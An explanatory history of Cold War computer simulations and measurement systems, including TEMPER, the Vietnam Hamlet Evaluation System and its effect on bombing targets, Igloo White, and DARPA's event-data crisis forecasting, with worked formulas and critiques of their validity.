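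Whether two-thirds is a good score depends on what it is compared with. Hermann, Phillips and Thorson (1973), in *Theories and Forecasting in International Relations*, point out that statistical tests usually compare a forecast with chance, which may be the wrong standard for someone who has to use the forecast. Bremer's test also concerned patterns across nations, such as how a country's characteristics go with its spending, and an official cannot predict from these what one country will do next month. The simulated worlds were closest in structure to early nineteenth-century Europe. If one period stood for a year, they changed much faster than Western countries had in recent times and looked more like nations preparing for war than nations in a depression. They fitted better if one period stood for a decade, and Bremer concluded that the model suited long trends better than short-term changes.

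Bremer was not the first to leave out the players. Oliver Benson had written the "Simple Diplomatic Game" at the University of Oklahoma in 1959, for a computer so limited that the program covered only 18 countries. Krend (1970), in *A Reconstruction of Oliver Benson's "Simple Diplomatic Game"*, rebuilt it from published descriptions and extended it to 25. The user picks a country to act, a target, and an intensity from 1, a diplomatic protest, to 9, all-out war. The program does the rest. It gives every country a "war potential", its share of the world's power, from nine kinds of data such as population, steel output and atomic weapons. It gives every country an interest in the target as well, based on distance, trade, alliances and military bases. The first result of an action is the product of the three:

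gain = war potential × interest × intensity

If a country with a fifth of the world's power and an interest of 0.5 starts a blockade, which counts as 0.4, it gains 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04. The other countries lose, and the program then calculates how each will act to recover its losses. It forbids war against an ally and nuclear war by a country without nuclear weapons. An ally that loses three times in a row because of its leader's adventures becomes neutral, and a neutral country that loses three times in a row joins the other side.

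Benson's design is crude, but it fits on a page, while TEMPER filled seven volumes. A reader can keep all of Benson's design in mind and dispute any part of it, such as the weights for the nine kinds of data, which came from intuition because no theory supplied them. Krend found that the exercise forced vague ideas into definite statements and exposed their consequences, as advocates of computer models had promised. Krend also suggested that as a builder adds more theory to such a model, it becomes harder to control what the program is actually simulating.

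### TEMPER's world

Clark Abt conceived TEMPER (Technological, Economic, Military and Political Evaluation Routine) at Raytheon, a company better known for missiles and radar. Raytheon paid for the first work itself before the Pentagon took over the funding. According to *TEMPER Volume V. Operations Manual* (1965), the program was written in FORTRAN and ran on a Control Data 1604B computer. Its purpose was to permit "quantitative analysis of a wide range of international conflict situations". Raytheon's *TEMPER Volume II The Theory of the Model* (1965) contains the equations and the reasoning behind them.

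The data cover 117 countries as of January 1, 1961. Since so many would have overloaded the computer, the user merges them into at most 39 "nation-groups", with up to one Western, one Eastern and one neutral group in each of 13 land regions. Seven sea regions connect the land regions. A group can fight only inside its own region, but it can trade with the rest of the world and send forces to friends elsewhere. The model runs in weekly steps, with 48 weeks to a year, for up to 480 weeks, or ten years. It covers conflict up to the point of general nuclear war.

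Each of the 39 groups compares the world as it perceives it with the world it would like, then acts to narrow the gap. Raytheon assumed that each group would move in a rational direction, though perhaps too far or not far enough. Four submodels carry out this process in the same order every simulated week.

The psychological submodel computes fear. A group feels tactical threat from the forces and activity of its neighbors in the region, and strategic threat from the other bloc's nuclear weapons. It feels political threat when its allies are in danger or cool toward it. All of these run from 0 to 1, and the program combines them with fixed weights:

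military threat = 2/3 × tactical threat + 1/3 × strategic threat

overall threat = (political threat + 2 × military threat) / 3

Threat then changes what a government wants. Every group has its own peacetime motives, such as its willingness to use force or to spend on defense, and for each motive there is a limit that is the same for all groups:

motivation = peacetime motive + (limit − peacetime motive) × threat

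In a single line of arithmetic, the model assumes that countries follow their own habits when they face no threat and all behave alike under total threat. This is a strong claim about politics, because it implies that Switzerland and China would want the same things if both felt totally threatened.

Governments in TEMPER also misjudge one another. The program takes the true value of, say, the other side's military activity, distorts it according to how hostile the observing government is, and adds a random error. Every second week, the West has a 30 percent chance of learning the East's level of military operations through secret intelligence, while the East has a 50 percent chance of learning the West's, because Western societies are more open. The random errors could produce absurd results, such as a government failing to register that it was at war, so the programmers added a check to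 correct that mistake.

The economic submodel runs once every 12 weeks. It computes production in six sectors and divides the output between government and private buyers, using curves that Raytheon took from Walt Rostow's theory of economic growth. Rostow, the same official who expected North Vietnam to give up its war to save its factories, held that all economies grow along the same path whatever their form of government. The submodel then computes trade, in which a country sells first to friends that are drifting away and then to whoever needs the goods. The military budget pays for the upkeep of existing forces and, if anything remains, for new ones.

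The war submodel computes each week's losses of men, equipment and land in every war under way, given the terrain and the forces on each side. It also moves ships and reinforcements. It can handle ten wars at once, and the run stops if an eleventh begins.

The decision submodel is the part that makes TEMPER an all-computer simulation. It measures each group's "problems" with its neighbors, for example the difference between the land it wants and the land it holds. It looks for bargains in which two rivals each reduce something that troubles the other. Then it decides whether each group should raise, lower or keep its level of military operations, on a scale that runs up to 10. The main formula, with letters simplified, is:

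U = P × G × V₁ − (1 − P) × L × V₂ − N − C − T + r

P is the chance of winning a conventional war. G is the share of the region the group could gain, and V₁ is the value it puts on the opponent's land. L is the share it could lose, and V₂ is the value it puts on its own land. N is the risk of a nuclear attack, C is the risk that the opponent retaliates with conventional forces, and T is a minimum gain the group demands before it acts. The last term, r, is a random number between −0.25 and 0.25. If U is above zero, the group escalates. If U is below −T, it backs down. Otherwise it does nothing.

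### North Vietnam in week 12

Raytheon printed a sample grouping that emphasizes Southeast Asia. North Vietnam is the only country in the region's Eastern group. South Vietnam shares the Western group with Thailand, and Cambodia and Burma are among the neutrals. The example below follows North Vietnam through simulated week 12, chosen because the quarterly routines also run then. It uses the volume's formulas with invented numbers.

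The week begins with a calculation of threat. North Vietnam sees South Vietnam's forces growing, so its tactical threat is 0.6. Its strategic threat is 0.3, so its military threat is 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. Its political threat is 0.2, so its overall threat is (0.2 + 2 × 0.5) / 3 = 0.4. If the government would spend 30 percent of its budget on defense in peacetime, and the limit for all countries is 70 percent, its new target is 0.3 + (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.4 = 0.46, or 46 percent.

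The program then works out North Vietnam's production for the quarter. The existing military budget covers the army's upkeep, with a little left for new units. The new target of 46 percent doesn't take effect until the yearly budget in week 48. North Vietnam is short of food, so it imports some, which raises its friendship with the seller. Because there is no war, the war submodel only moves ships and troops that set out earlier.

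In the program's calculation for the quarrel between North and South Vietnam, the North holds 15 percent of the region and wants 35 percent, so G is 0.2. It suspects the South of wanting another 5 percent, so L is 0.05. If the North values the South's land at 10 units and its own at 12, and its chance of winning is 0.45, the possible gain is worth 0.45 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.90 and the possible loss 0.55 × 0.05 × 12 = 0.33. Subtracting the loss from the gain, then taking off 0.20 for the nuclear risk, 0.15 for conventional retaliation and 0.30 for the minimum gain, leaves −0.08. The random number can move this result anywhere between −0.33 and 0.17.

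Chance therefore decides what North Vietnam does. In this example it escalates in 34 percent of runs, does nothing in 60 percent and backs down in 6 percent. A user could learn very little from a single run of TEMPER about what North Vietnam was likely to do. The user would need many runs, and the results would reflect the spread of the random number as well as the balance of forces.

If the week's draw does favor escalation, the change is small. With Raytheon's settings, a government outside a war can raise its operations by at most 0.05 points a week, so it needs at least 20 weeks to climb one point on the scale. This makes a surprise attack hard to produce. Finally, both sides ask their friends for forces. The United States shares a region only with Canada in this grouping, so it cannot attack North Vietnam directly and instead enters the conflict by shipping troops to the South. Their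 arrival strengthens the South and so increases the threat the North feels in the following weeks.

The Viet Cong do not appear in this account because TEMPER has no separate place for them. Its basic assumptions include a united population in each nation-group. Raytheon concedes that the model does not directly include subversion or internal dissent, but says users could represent them to a limited extent through the design of the groups. That would have been hard in Southeast Asia, where North Vietnam occupies the only Eastern slot. A user could either ignore the guerrillas or count them as part of North Vietnam, which would turn a rebellion into an invasion. In the SIGMA games, the human team playing Red represented both Hanoi and the Viet Cong, so it could move troops and stir up villages in the same turn. TEMPER, which came out of the same office, could simulate a war over South Vietnam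 only as two armies fighting for land.

TEMPER's rules for war were closer to the players' views than to those of the officials who favored gradual bombing. Once a war begins, a side whose costs are mounting faster raises its level of operations. Peace comes when both sides' losses exceed their gains and their zeal for the war, but losses also increase zeal. Bombing that hurt North Vietnam would therefore tend to make it fight harder at first. This matches what happened in the SIGMA games and then in the war, but it doesn't confirm the model, because Raytheon's staff assumed the rule rather than finding it in the results. Users could also change the settings, so a believer in bombing could have set North Vietnam's zeal low enough to make it stop fighting.

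### The 1966 evaluation

Unlike most sponsors of such models, the Joint War Games Agency commissioned an outside review, led by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT. *TEMPER as a Model of International Relations* (Pool, White and colleagues, 1966) assessed whether each of the model's main assumptions had scientific support, whether it mattered for managing a crisis, and whether it mattered for decisions by the United States and the Defense Department. It also examined the equations and routines for the political parts of the model. Experts in the field thus checked the model's logic and premises, but this was not validation in the strict sense, because reading the assumptions cannot show whether a run that started in January 1961 would have reproduced the next five years.

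The reviewers recommended that the agency drop, change or merge some routines, correct errors and ambiguities, and simplify some of the model's propositions. Raytheon's volume contains several ambiguities. In one passage, a government that receives both open reports and secret intelligence believes the open reports. Four pages later, it believes the intelligence and ignores the open reports. The volume also says that T, the minimum gain, rises with a government's taste for military force, which is meant to represent a greater willingness to gamble, but in the formula a higher T makes escalation less likely. Either the text or the program was wrong, and a user with only a printout of results could not have noticed.

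The most radical advice was to break TEMPER up. Pool and colleagues wanted a family of partial models, each covering one piece of the problem, that people could use interactively while analyzing a crisis. Time-sharing, which let several users work at terminals connected to one computer, had just made this practical. Analysts could then change an assumption, see the effect immediately, and supply the political judgment that the program lacked. This would in effect have turned an all-computer simulation back into a man-machine one. Even so, Pool and colleagues found strengths and new features in the design and judged it potentially a powerful device for studying international relations.

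Pool had a commercial interest in simulation when the agency asked him whether one was worth keeping. He had helped found the Simulmatics Corporation, which sold computer simulation and social research and did business with the Defense Department. A harsh verdict on simulation in general would have hurt the company's business, and it could have bid for work on a program of new partial models. This doesn't show that his advice was wrong. Krend later saw the same danger in complicated models, with no contract at stake, and Pool's enthusiasm for time-sharing can be explained by his teaching at MIT, a center of that technology. But the hopeful part of his advice deserves less weight than the criticism, which went against his interest.

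### How much anyone used it

There is little evidence that anyone used TEMPER. In its foreword, Raytheon admits that the volume on how to play and analyze a game fell far short of a handbook, for lack of gaming experience, time and money. So after four years of data collection and programming, the people who built TEMPER had hardly run it as a game. The Joint War Games Agency had the program, and its officers had encouraged and guided the project from early on, but no official is known to have relied on a TEMPER run for a decision on Vietnam or anything else. The SIGMA games, by contrast, left memoranda from people who believed their results and from people who refused to believe them.

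Outside researchers could not take over TEMPER. Hayward Alker and Ronald Brunner published a comparison of it with the Inter-Nation Simulation and the MIT style of political-military game in 1969, but Krend noted in March 1970 that the program was not available to interested researchers. The social scientist John Raser, whom Bremer quotes, blamed TEMPER's problems more on who controlled it than on its equations. It belonged to people "who must justify its existence by immediate use in policy development", so they treated it as a finished product, and Raser expected its weaknesses to be permanent. The Inter-Nation Simulation was still in the hands of researchers who could change it, and by 1970 it had a family of descendants.

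The comparison is a little unfair, because the Northwestern researchers did not have to advise generals, and a research tool can stay unfinished for twenty years without harm. Still, Bremer could compare the old simulation with a new one and report which matched the world better, while TEMPER's sponsors received a list of errors and a proposal to start again in smaller pieces. The TEMPER program has no definite end date. In January 1972 a letter from the Joint War Games Agency lifted the restrictions on Raytheon's theory volume, making it public.

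## Computers and the Vietnam War, 1961–1973

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who thought the SIGMA games put too much weight on human emotions, preferred numbers. In the 1950s he had brought operations research, the mathematical study of how to run large organizations, to the Ford Motor Company. When he took over the Pentagon in 1961, he recruited analysts from RAND to apply it to defense. During the war, clerks entered field reports into mainframe computers in Saigon and Washington. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin 2017) draws much of its data from the computers' tapes, which survived because lawyers in a case involving IBM had subpoenaed them.

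American strategy rested on two policies, attrition and pacification, and Travis (1990), in *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968*, examines how officials measured each. Attrition meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and the military tracked it through estimates of enemy strength. Pacification meant bringing the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control, and officials tracked it with the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), which began in January 1967. The HES was a set of indicators for thousands of rural settlements, updated monthly, and it did not simulate or forecast anything. Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, calls it highly controversial even at the time.

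### How a hamlet got its grade

In the first version, the American officer who advised each South Vietnamese district chief filled in a worksheet every month for every hamlet in the district. The adviser graded eighteen indicators from A (best) to E. Some concerned security, such as how long it would take Viet Cong units from outside to reach the hamlet, and others concerned development, such as schools and clinics. A separate list covered problems such as corrupt officials and refugees. The hamlet's score was the average of its letter grades, with A worth 5 points and E worth 1.

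Advisers did not always know what the words on the worksheet meant. They asked whether the Viet Cong's travel time meant time on foot or by motorized sampan. Some remarked that many parts of the United States would struggle to earn an A for development. Others gave hamlets an E for health because no military medical team had visited, although a good government clinic was five kilometers away. The guidelines allowed a higher grade in such cases, but these advisers had read only the worksheet.

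After two studies in 1968 showed that the letter grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, the government hired a consulting firm to design a more objective version. From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly, and a computer worked out the grade. It grouped most of the questions into 19 submodels. For each submodel, it first assumed that the hamlet was equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A to E. It then revised those probabilities to account for each answer, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence.

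Suppose a submodel uses two answers about a hamlet: guerrillas attacked it a few times during the period, and no armed guerrillas are based in it. The computer needs the frequency of each answer among hamlets of each class. The following calculation uses invented numbers.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "a few attacks" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance of "no armed guerrillas based here" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
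| Product of the two | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the class (product ÷ 0.63) | 14% | 38% | 32% | 13% | 3% |

The submodel's score is the average of the points for the five classes, weighted by these probabilities:

score = (5 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.24 + 3 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.02) / 0.63 ≈ 3.48

The computer rounds 3.48 to 3, so the hamlet gets a C, even though B is its most likely class. It then combines the submodels' rounded scores two or three at a time. It averages pairs and rounds down, so if a second submodel gives this hamlet a 4, the average is 3.5 and the combined grade is still C. The computer keeps combining scores until one letter remains.

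If the chance of "a few attacks" in an A hamlet were 0.12 instead of 0.10, the first score would be 3.52, which rounds to 4, and the combined grade would be B. Nobody knew these chances to within two percentage points. The new version had replaced the adviser's judgment of each hamlet with other officers' guesses about hamlets in general. For one submodel, the designers surveyed officers, telling them they had been selected to help design "a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers differed widely, and the designers discarded those more than two standard deviations from the average and averaged the rest. The same question could also carry different probabilities in different submodels.

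The forms went from the district to the province for review and then to Saigon for processing. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, an online guide to the system's manuals, lists the programs that handled them, including programs that edited the data, updated the files, calculated the Bayesian scores and merged them. Military planners received one letter for each hamlet, along with national and provincial trends. The computer never stored the unrounded scores, so a planner could not see whether a C had nearly been a B.

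Officials summarized the system for the press and Congress as the percentage of people living in hamlets graded A, B or C, whom they called relatively secure. Everyone in a hamlet counted toward this figure even if the hamlet barely earned its C, while a hamlet just below that grade added no one. In November 1967 officials told reporters that about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in secure areas. At the end of January 1968 the communists attacked cities and towns across the country in the Tet Offensive. The attacks discredited the impression of progress that the percentage had given, though they did not prove the hamlet grades false, since most of the fighting was in towns.

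### Testing the advisers

In June 1967 the American command in Vietnam decided that an organization with no stake in the Hamlet Evaluation System should test it. The contract went to the Simulmatics Corporation, co-founded by Ithiel de Sola Pool, the MIT political scientist who had evaluated TEMPER. Simulmatics was already in Vietnam doing research for ARPA (now DARPA), including a study of how to persuade Viet Cong to defect. The hamlet study was separate work for an Army evaluation unit.

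Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, tested whether advisers' grades were reliable, meaning whether other observers saw the same hamlets in the same way. They did not claim to validate the grades. They wrote that nobody had an absolute measure of pacification to compare them with. Teams of American analysts and officers questioned advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of these, students from Saigon University, who did not appear to be part of the same project, interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The analysts turned the interviews into letter grades and compared them with the advisers' grades. Hamlets graded E or held by the Viet Cong were too dangerous to visit, so the test left out the places where a wrong grade might have mattered most.

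The advisers' overall grades correlated at .35 with grades based on interviews with hamlet chiefs, .23 with the analysts' own grades, and .07 with grades based on interviews with residents, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Agreement was much closer on security than on development. The advisers' security grades correlated at .53 with those from both the chiefs and the analysts, but their development grades correlated at .30 with the chiefs' and .14 with the analysts'. The advisers also graded development more favorably than the other sources did, but not security.

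Pool and colleagues concluded that the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) was "basically sound" for the country as a whole and down to the district level. They relied partly on how often two grades for a hamlet fell within one letter of each other. This is a weak test because about 82 percent of the hamlets in the sample had a B or a C, so two careless raters would often come that close. According to the study, the advisers and the residents agreed within one letter in 68.9 percent of hamlets, and chance alone would have produced 66.8 percent. Pool and colleagues reasonably answer that the interviews were unreliable too, which lowers any measure of agreement. Residents may also have been wary of telling strangers about the guerrillas. But this means only that the low figures don't prove the advisers wrong. There is real evidence for the security grades but very little for the development grades.

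The study is more convincing on which advisers agreed with the analysts. Of 16 advisers with some training in Vietnamese, 14 gave their districts average grades within one letter of the analysts', compared with 6 of 12 advisers without it. Workload also mattered. Advisers spent an average of 12.3 hours a month gathering the information, choosing grades and filling in forms. An adviser with 50 hamlets had to choose 900 letters, which at that average left about 49 seconds for each. RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that two factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 percent of the variation that the items shared. Saigon may therefore have learned little more from the dozens of separate judgments than it would have from two general impressions.

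Critics suspected that officers inflated the grades to please their superiors, but Pool and colleagues found little sign of it in 1967. Only one of the 40 advisers said that he considered how his superior would receive his ratings, and two said that South Vietnamese officials had pressed them over a grade, without success. Officers at province headquarters denied using the grades to judge advisers. The interviewers promised anonymity, but officers could be expected to give these answers whether or not they were true. Pool and colleagues also found no steady rise in the grades over each adviser's tour, but they could not rule out that advisers left declines unreported. They warned that superiors might begin to judge advisers by their scores as the system became more prominent.

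David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote in a memoir that advisers inflated their answers over time. Dell and Querubin point out that scores tended to get worse in the years they studied, which is hard to reconcile with general inflation. They consider the data reasonable but noisy. The pressure on troops to report enemy dead seems to have been worse. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined the accusation that the body count encouraged soldiers to break the rules on whom they could shoot, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in it.

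Few commanders used the Hamlet Evaluation System to run the war in 1967. Pool and colleagues found that at the headquarters of three of the four military regions, a major or captain read the reports mainly to prepare briefings. Some staff said a computer could not handle this kind of war, and others did not trust the grades. Simulmatics recommended keeping the system, improving the instructions and eventually turning it into an information bank on every hamlet. It also proposed five or six case studies of individual hamlets, which was the kind of work it sold. Still, its report openly included the .07 figure. The company went bankrupt in 1970.

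### Rounding and bombs

By the end of the 1960s the air war was so large that planners could no longer answer a detailed set of questions before each mission, and most missions in South Vietnam followed quotas set in advance. The Air Force used the hamlet security grades as one of several considerations in choosing targets, along with the position of friendly troops and enemy movements. Dell and Querubin realized they could use the grades' role in targeting to study the effects of the bombing.

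Planners bombed places where the guerrillas were already strong, so comparing bombed hamlets with others cannot isolate the effect of bombing. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of a rounding line. Two hamlets might have nearly identical answers to the 169 questions, but one scored 4.49 on a submodel and the other 4.51, so the first got a B and the second an A. Nobody in the field could have deliberately put a hamlet on one side of the line, because nobody saw the unrounded scores. The economists reconstructed those scores from the surviving tapes and from probability tables they found in uncataloged papers at Fort McNair in Washington.

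In the quarter after the computer assigned a grade, the share of months with air or artillery fire near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a cutoff between grades than in those just above it. The average was 28 percent. The grade thus worked like a lottery, exposing some hamlets to somewhat more fire than others much like them, and the economists could follow both groups until the Americans withdrew in early 1973.

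Bombing strengthened the guerrillas. According to the estimates, going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an overall average of 38 percent. It raised the chance of an active Viet Cong political organization by 25 points and of an attack on local forces, officials or civilians by 9 points. Guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so the increase did not come only from troops moving between villages. Bombing also weakened the government, lowering the chance that it regularly collected taxes by 25 points and the chance that villagers had access to a primary school by 16 points.

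The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Over the whole period, falling below a line raised bombing by only 4.4 points, so the raw difference in guerrilla squads between the two groups was about 4.5 points. Dell and Querubin scaled this difference up to show the effect of an average amount of bombing, which also widened the margin of error. For guerrilla squads, the 95 percent range runs from about 5 points to about 49. The estimates apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a low grade, and don't show what happened where planners had good intelligence about a particular target.

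Several checks support the result. Before the grades came out, hamlets on either side of the lines were alike in nearly every respect the economists measured. In 1969, when the computer calculated the new scores as a trial and nobody sent them to planners, falling below a line made no difference to bombing. In later years, falling below a line did not immediately affect where ground troops operated, so the bombing is the most likely cause. Military records of attacks and operations, which did not depend on the advisers, also support the result, as do opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers. A second comparison provides weaker evidence. Along the boundary between two military regions, hamlets on the Marines' side suffered fewer attacks than hamlets on the Army's side. The Marines put more effort into local security and aid, while the Army relied more on firepower, but other differences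 between the two services could explain some of the gap.

A low grade also led to more bombing, which made the hamlet less secure, so the next quarter's answers produced another low grade and more bombing. To a planner who saw only the letter grades, the decline would have looked like proof that the hamlet had deserved its low grade.

McNamara's successors had the answers, the grades and the records of strikes in the same file, but no one is known to have used them to ask whether the bombing worked. This was partly excusable, because they had not kept the unrounded scores that make the comparison possible. But Dell and Querubin get similar estimates from ordinary correlations, which an analyst could have run in 1971. Those correlations could not have proved that the bombs caused the trouble, but they could have given someone a reason to look further. The historian Gregory Daddis, whom they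 cite, blames an overreliance on summary statistics rather than a lack of effort by those who collected the data. Robert Komer, who had directed the pacification program, wrote in 1970 that the system's "full exploitation may have to be left to the academic community". Academics did later use the data. Besides the bombing study, *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used it to show that killings of civilians depended on how much territory each side controlled.

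In *Impact of Pacification on Insurgency in South Vietnam* (1970), Komer argued that pacification, the program that the HES measured, had brought at least an immediate improvement in the government's ability to cope with the rural insurgency. South Vietnamese officials kept filling in the HES forms for about a year after the Americans left, and the files at the US National Archives run to 1974. The South Vietnamese government fell in April 1975.

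### Counting trucks and counting battles

The HES could be checked against other evidence, such as interviews and attack records. There was less such evidence for Igloo White, an electronic system that the Air Force ran from late 1967 to early 1973. Aircraft dropped thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South. The sensors picked up sounds and vibrations, and other aircraft relayed the signals to a center in Thailand, where IBM computers estimated where a convoy was heading and when it would get there. Controllers then sent planes to bomb that point, and the crews often dropped their bombs without seeing a truck.

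The Air Force judged Igloo White mainly by the number of trucks it destroyed, and the count came from the same crews and instruments used in the attacks. A sensor could fall silent because a convoy had been destroyed or because it had parked. In 1970 the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks than American intelligence believed North Vietnam had. Reconnaissance planes found far fewer wrecks, and skeptics joked that a Great Laotian Truck Eater devoured them at night. Igloo White did not cut the supply route, and in the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery.

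Some of the best arguments against the war's strategy came from the Pentagon's own quantitative analysts, so counting itself did not mislead the Pentagon. McNamara's Office of Systems Analysis found that more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to fresh intelligence. It also tested the idea behind attrition, the "crossover point" at which the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them. In the spring of 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, asked for up to 200,000 more troops to reach that point. Alain Enthoven, who headed the office, told McNamara that the plan would fail. Records showed that the enemy started most firefights, so it could limit its losses by fighting less often.

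Enthoven then accepted Westmoreland's assumptions for the sake of argument and calculated that, at best, the extra troops would make the enemy lose about 400 more men a week than it could replace. At that rate, destroying its forces would take ten years. He used the military's own casualty figures, which were probably too high, so it would probably have taken even longer. That summer President Johnson approved an increase of around 50,000 troops instead of 200,000. It is hard to say how much Enthoven's calculation influenced the decision, because McNamara already had doubts about the war and political limits on calling up the reserves also counted against the larger request. Attrition remained the strategy until after the Tet Offensive.

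## Crisis forecasts from news reports, 1966–1982

Charles McClelland, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, directed the World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) with money from DARPA. Starting with the January 1966 issues of *The New York Times*, coders used numerical codes to record what governments did to one another. Ten years later DARPA began to build a computer system on these records, the Early Warning and Monitoring System (EWAMS). Users could name two countries, or a country and a region, and get a monthly probability of a crisis between them.

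### From a newspaper report to a record

Each of these event-data records contains an actor, a target, a date and a type of act. *International Affairs Indicators for Defense Decision-Making* (Rubin, 1973) lists 63 types of act, each with a number, from surrender (011) to military engagement (223). The coders recorded only newsworthy acts, leaving out trade, mail, tourism and everyday diplomacy. Between 1966 and 1970 they entered more than 40,000 records, or about 22 a day.

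On September 1, 1977, Britain and the United States warned Rhodesia that rejecting their plan for a transfer of power would probably plunge the region into an economic and military disaster. The coders entered the warning like this:

| Date | Actor | Type of act | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1, 1977 | 200 (United Kingdom) | 160 (give warning) | 552 (Rhodesia) |
| September 1, 1977 | 2 (United States) | 160 (give warning) | 552 (Rhodesia) |

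One joint statement by two governments counts as two acts. Coders also had to decide what kind of act a statement was. When Rhodesian troops seized a town in Mozambique that year, the United States said this could have "extremely serious consequences" for the region. The coder called the statement a warning, but another coder might have called it a threat without specific sanctions, which has a different number. In August 1978 the British foreign secretary, David Owen, said there was a real risk of civil war in Rhodesia by the end of the year. The file also lists this as a British warning to Rhodesia, and so as a hostile act, although Owen was only making a forecast.

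The records also depend on what editors found interesting. Before 1968 they show almost no dealings between the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, because little of the constant contact between the two allies reached an American newspaper. In 1968 the counts rose because Moscow was quarreling with the reformers in Prague, and probably also because reporters had begun to pay attention. The arrival of reporters can itself be a sign of trouble, so a forecaster might not mind the mixture, but a crisis in a place that the *Times* did not cover would not appear in the records at all. The paper's American viewpoint also affects the totals. In 1970 and 1971, 34 percent of the Soviet Union's recorded dealings were with the United States, while only 18 percent of American dealings were with the Soviet Union. An American newspaper could be expected to report what Moscow did to Washington more fully than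 what it did to Warsaw.

### Measuring volume and variety

The simplest measure is the number of acts in a month or quarter. Davies and Bell (1978), in *Users Guide to the Early Warning and Monitoring System*, print such counts for Soviet acts toward the United States. There were 16 in the first quarter of 1975 and 62 in the second quarter of 1977. To show whether 62 was unusual, the program compared it with earlier quarters by means of a z-score:

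z = (this period's count − average of earlier counts) / standard deviation of earlier counts

The 62 acts had a z-score of 1.49, so the quarter was about one and a half standard deviations busier than normal.

A busy quarter may be friendly, so the program also computed "tension", the degree to which hostile acts outnumbered cooperative ones. Davies and Bell do not print the formula, but their figures fit this one:

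tension = 100 × hostile acts / (all acts + 1)

In the second quarter of 1977, 37 of the 62 acts were hostile, which gives a tension of 100 × 37 / 63 = 58.7. In the first quarter of 1978, 26 of only 35 acts were hostile, so tension was 72.2. In the next quarter the number of acts rose to 63, and tension fell to 50. Whether a user worried more about the winter or the spring of 1978 would therefore have depended on whether they watched tension or the number of acts.

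The tension score also gives every hostile act the same weight. Of the 32 hostile Soviet acts in the spring of 1978, 24 were accusations, and the score would have been the same if they had been armed attacks.

The last measure concerns variety. McClelland had already used the idea in a study of the disputes over Berlin between 1948 and 1963. In ordinary times two governments do the same few things to each other, but in a crisis they may try everything, so a wider mix of acts could be a sign of trouble. EWAMS sorted acts into 22 types, ten cooperative and twelve hostile, and measured the mix with a formula from information theory:

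uncertainty = −Σ (p × log₂ p) / log₂ 22

Here p is each type's share of the acts. The result is 0 if all the acts are of one type and 1 if they are spread evenly over all 22. The 16 Soviet acts toward the United States in the first quarter of 1975 were 3 comments, 5 consultations, 2 agreements, 3 accusations, 1 protest and 2 cuts in routine relations. Each type with 3 acts adds 0.453 to the sum, the type with 5 adds 0.524, each type with 2 adds 0.375, and the single protest adds 0.250. The total is 2.43, and dividing it by log₂ 22 (4.46) gives 0.545, the figure in the program's table.

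This measure does not distinguish friendly acts from hostile ones. Sixteen acts spread in the same way over six kinds of cooperation would also score 0.545. The score also depends on the coders, because moving one act from "warn" to "threaten" can change it when nothing has changed between the governments.

### A trial with 69 officials

The first people to offer such measures to the Pentagon worked for Consolidated Analysis Centers Inc. (CACI), a consulting company. Rubin, who wrote its report, wanted indicators that would do for defense what gross national product and the unemployment rate did for economic policy. CACI's main one, "relations", ran from −1 for a wholly hostile pair of countries to +1 for a wholly friendly pair:

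relations = (friendly acts − hostile acts) / (friendly acts + hostile acts + ½ × neutral acts)

If two countries exchange 12 friendly, 20 hostile and 16 neutral acts in a year, their score is −8 / (32 + 8) = −0.2. Rubin writes that CACI adjusted its measures until they "seem to depict 'reality'". This is a sensible way to design an indicator, but a later match with well-known events does not validate it.

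CACI then presented the indicator to potential users in six half-day seminars for 69 participants at places such as the Army War College, the State Department's Foreign Service Institute and the staff of the director of central intelligence. Participants rated relations between twenty pairs of countries on the scale from −1 to +1 for 1966–67 and for 1970–71, and forecast them for 1975. They saw the indicator's past and present values for only ten of the pairs, and were free to ignore them.

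The group's median rating differed from the indicator by 0.07 for the past and 0.08 for the present when participants saw the indicator values, and by 0.33 and 0.25 when they did not. Rubin concluded that the participants had used the indicators and found them acceptable, and that seeing the values had helped their memories, which seemed to fade for the earlier period.

Rubin also gave a less favorable explanation, that participants would have stayed close to any number CACI showed them. The trial could not rule this out. CACI could have tested it by showing some participants false values. If their ratings had followed those just as closely, the agreement would have reflected suggestibility instead of the quality of the indicator. Rubin promised later experiments to separate the two effects. The ratings made without the indicator are better evidence. A gap of about 0.3 on a scale two points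 wide suggests that the formula roughly matched the officials' view of the world, though a gap that size could place a pair the officials thought neutral well into the friendly or hostile range.

### DARPA's Crisis Management Program

DARPA paid for basic research on crises from 1974 to 1976 and then turned to tools that officials could use. More than fifteen universities, companies and research institutes, including RAND and the Brookings Institution, took part in this work, which formed DARPA's Crisis Management Program. One half of the program, whose main product was EWAMS, was meant to warn of crises, and the other half was meant to help officials once a crisis had begun.

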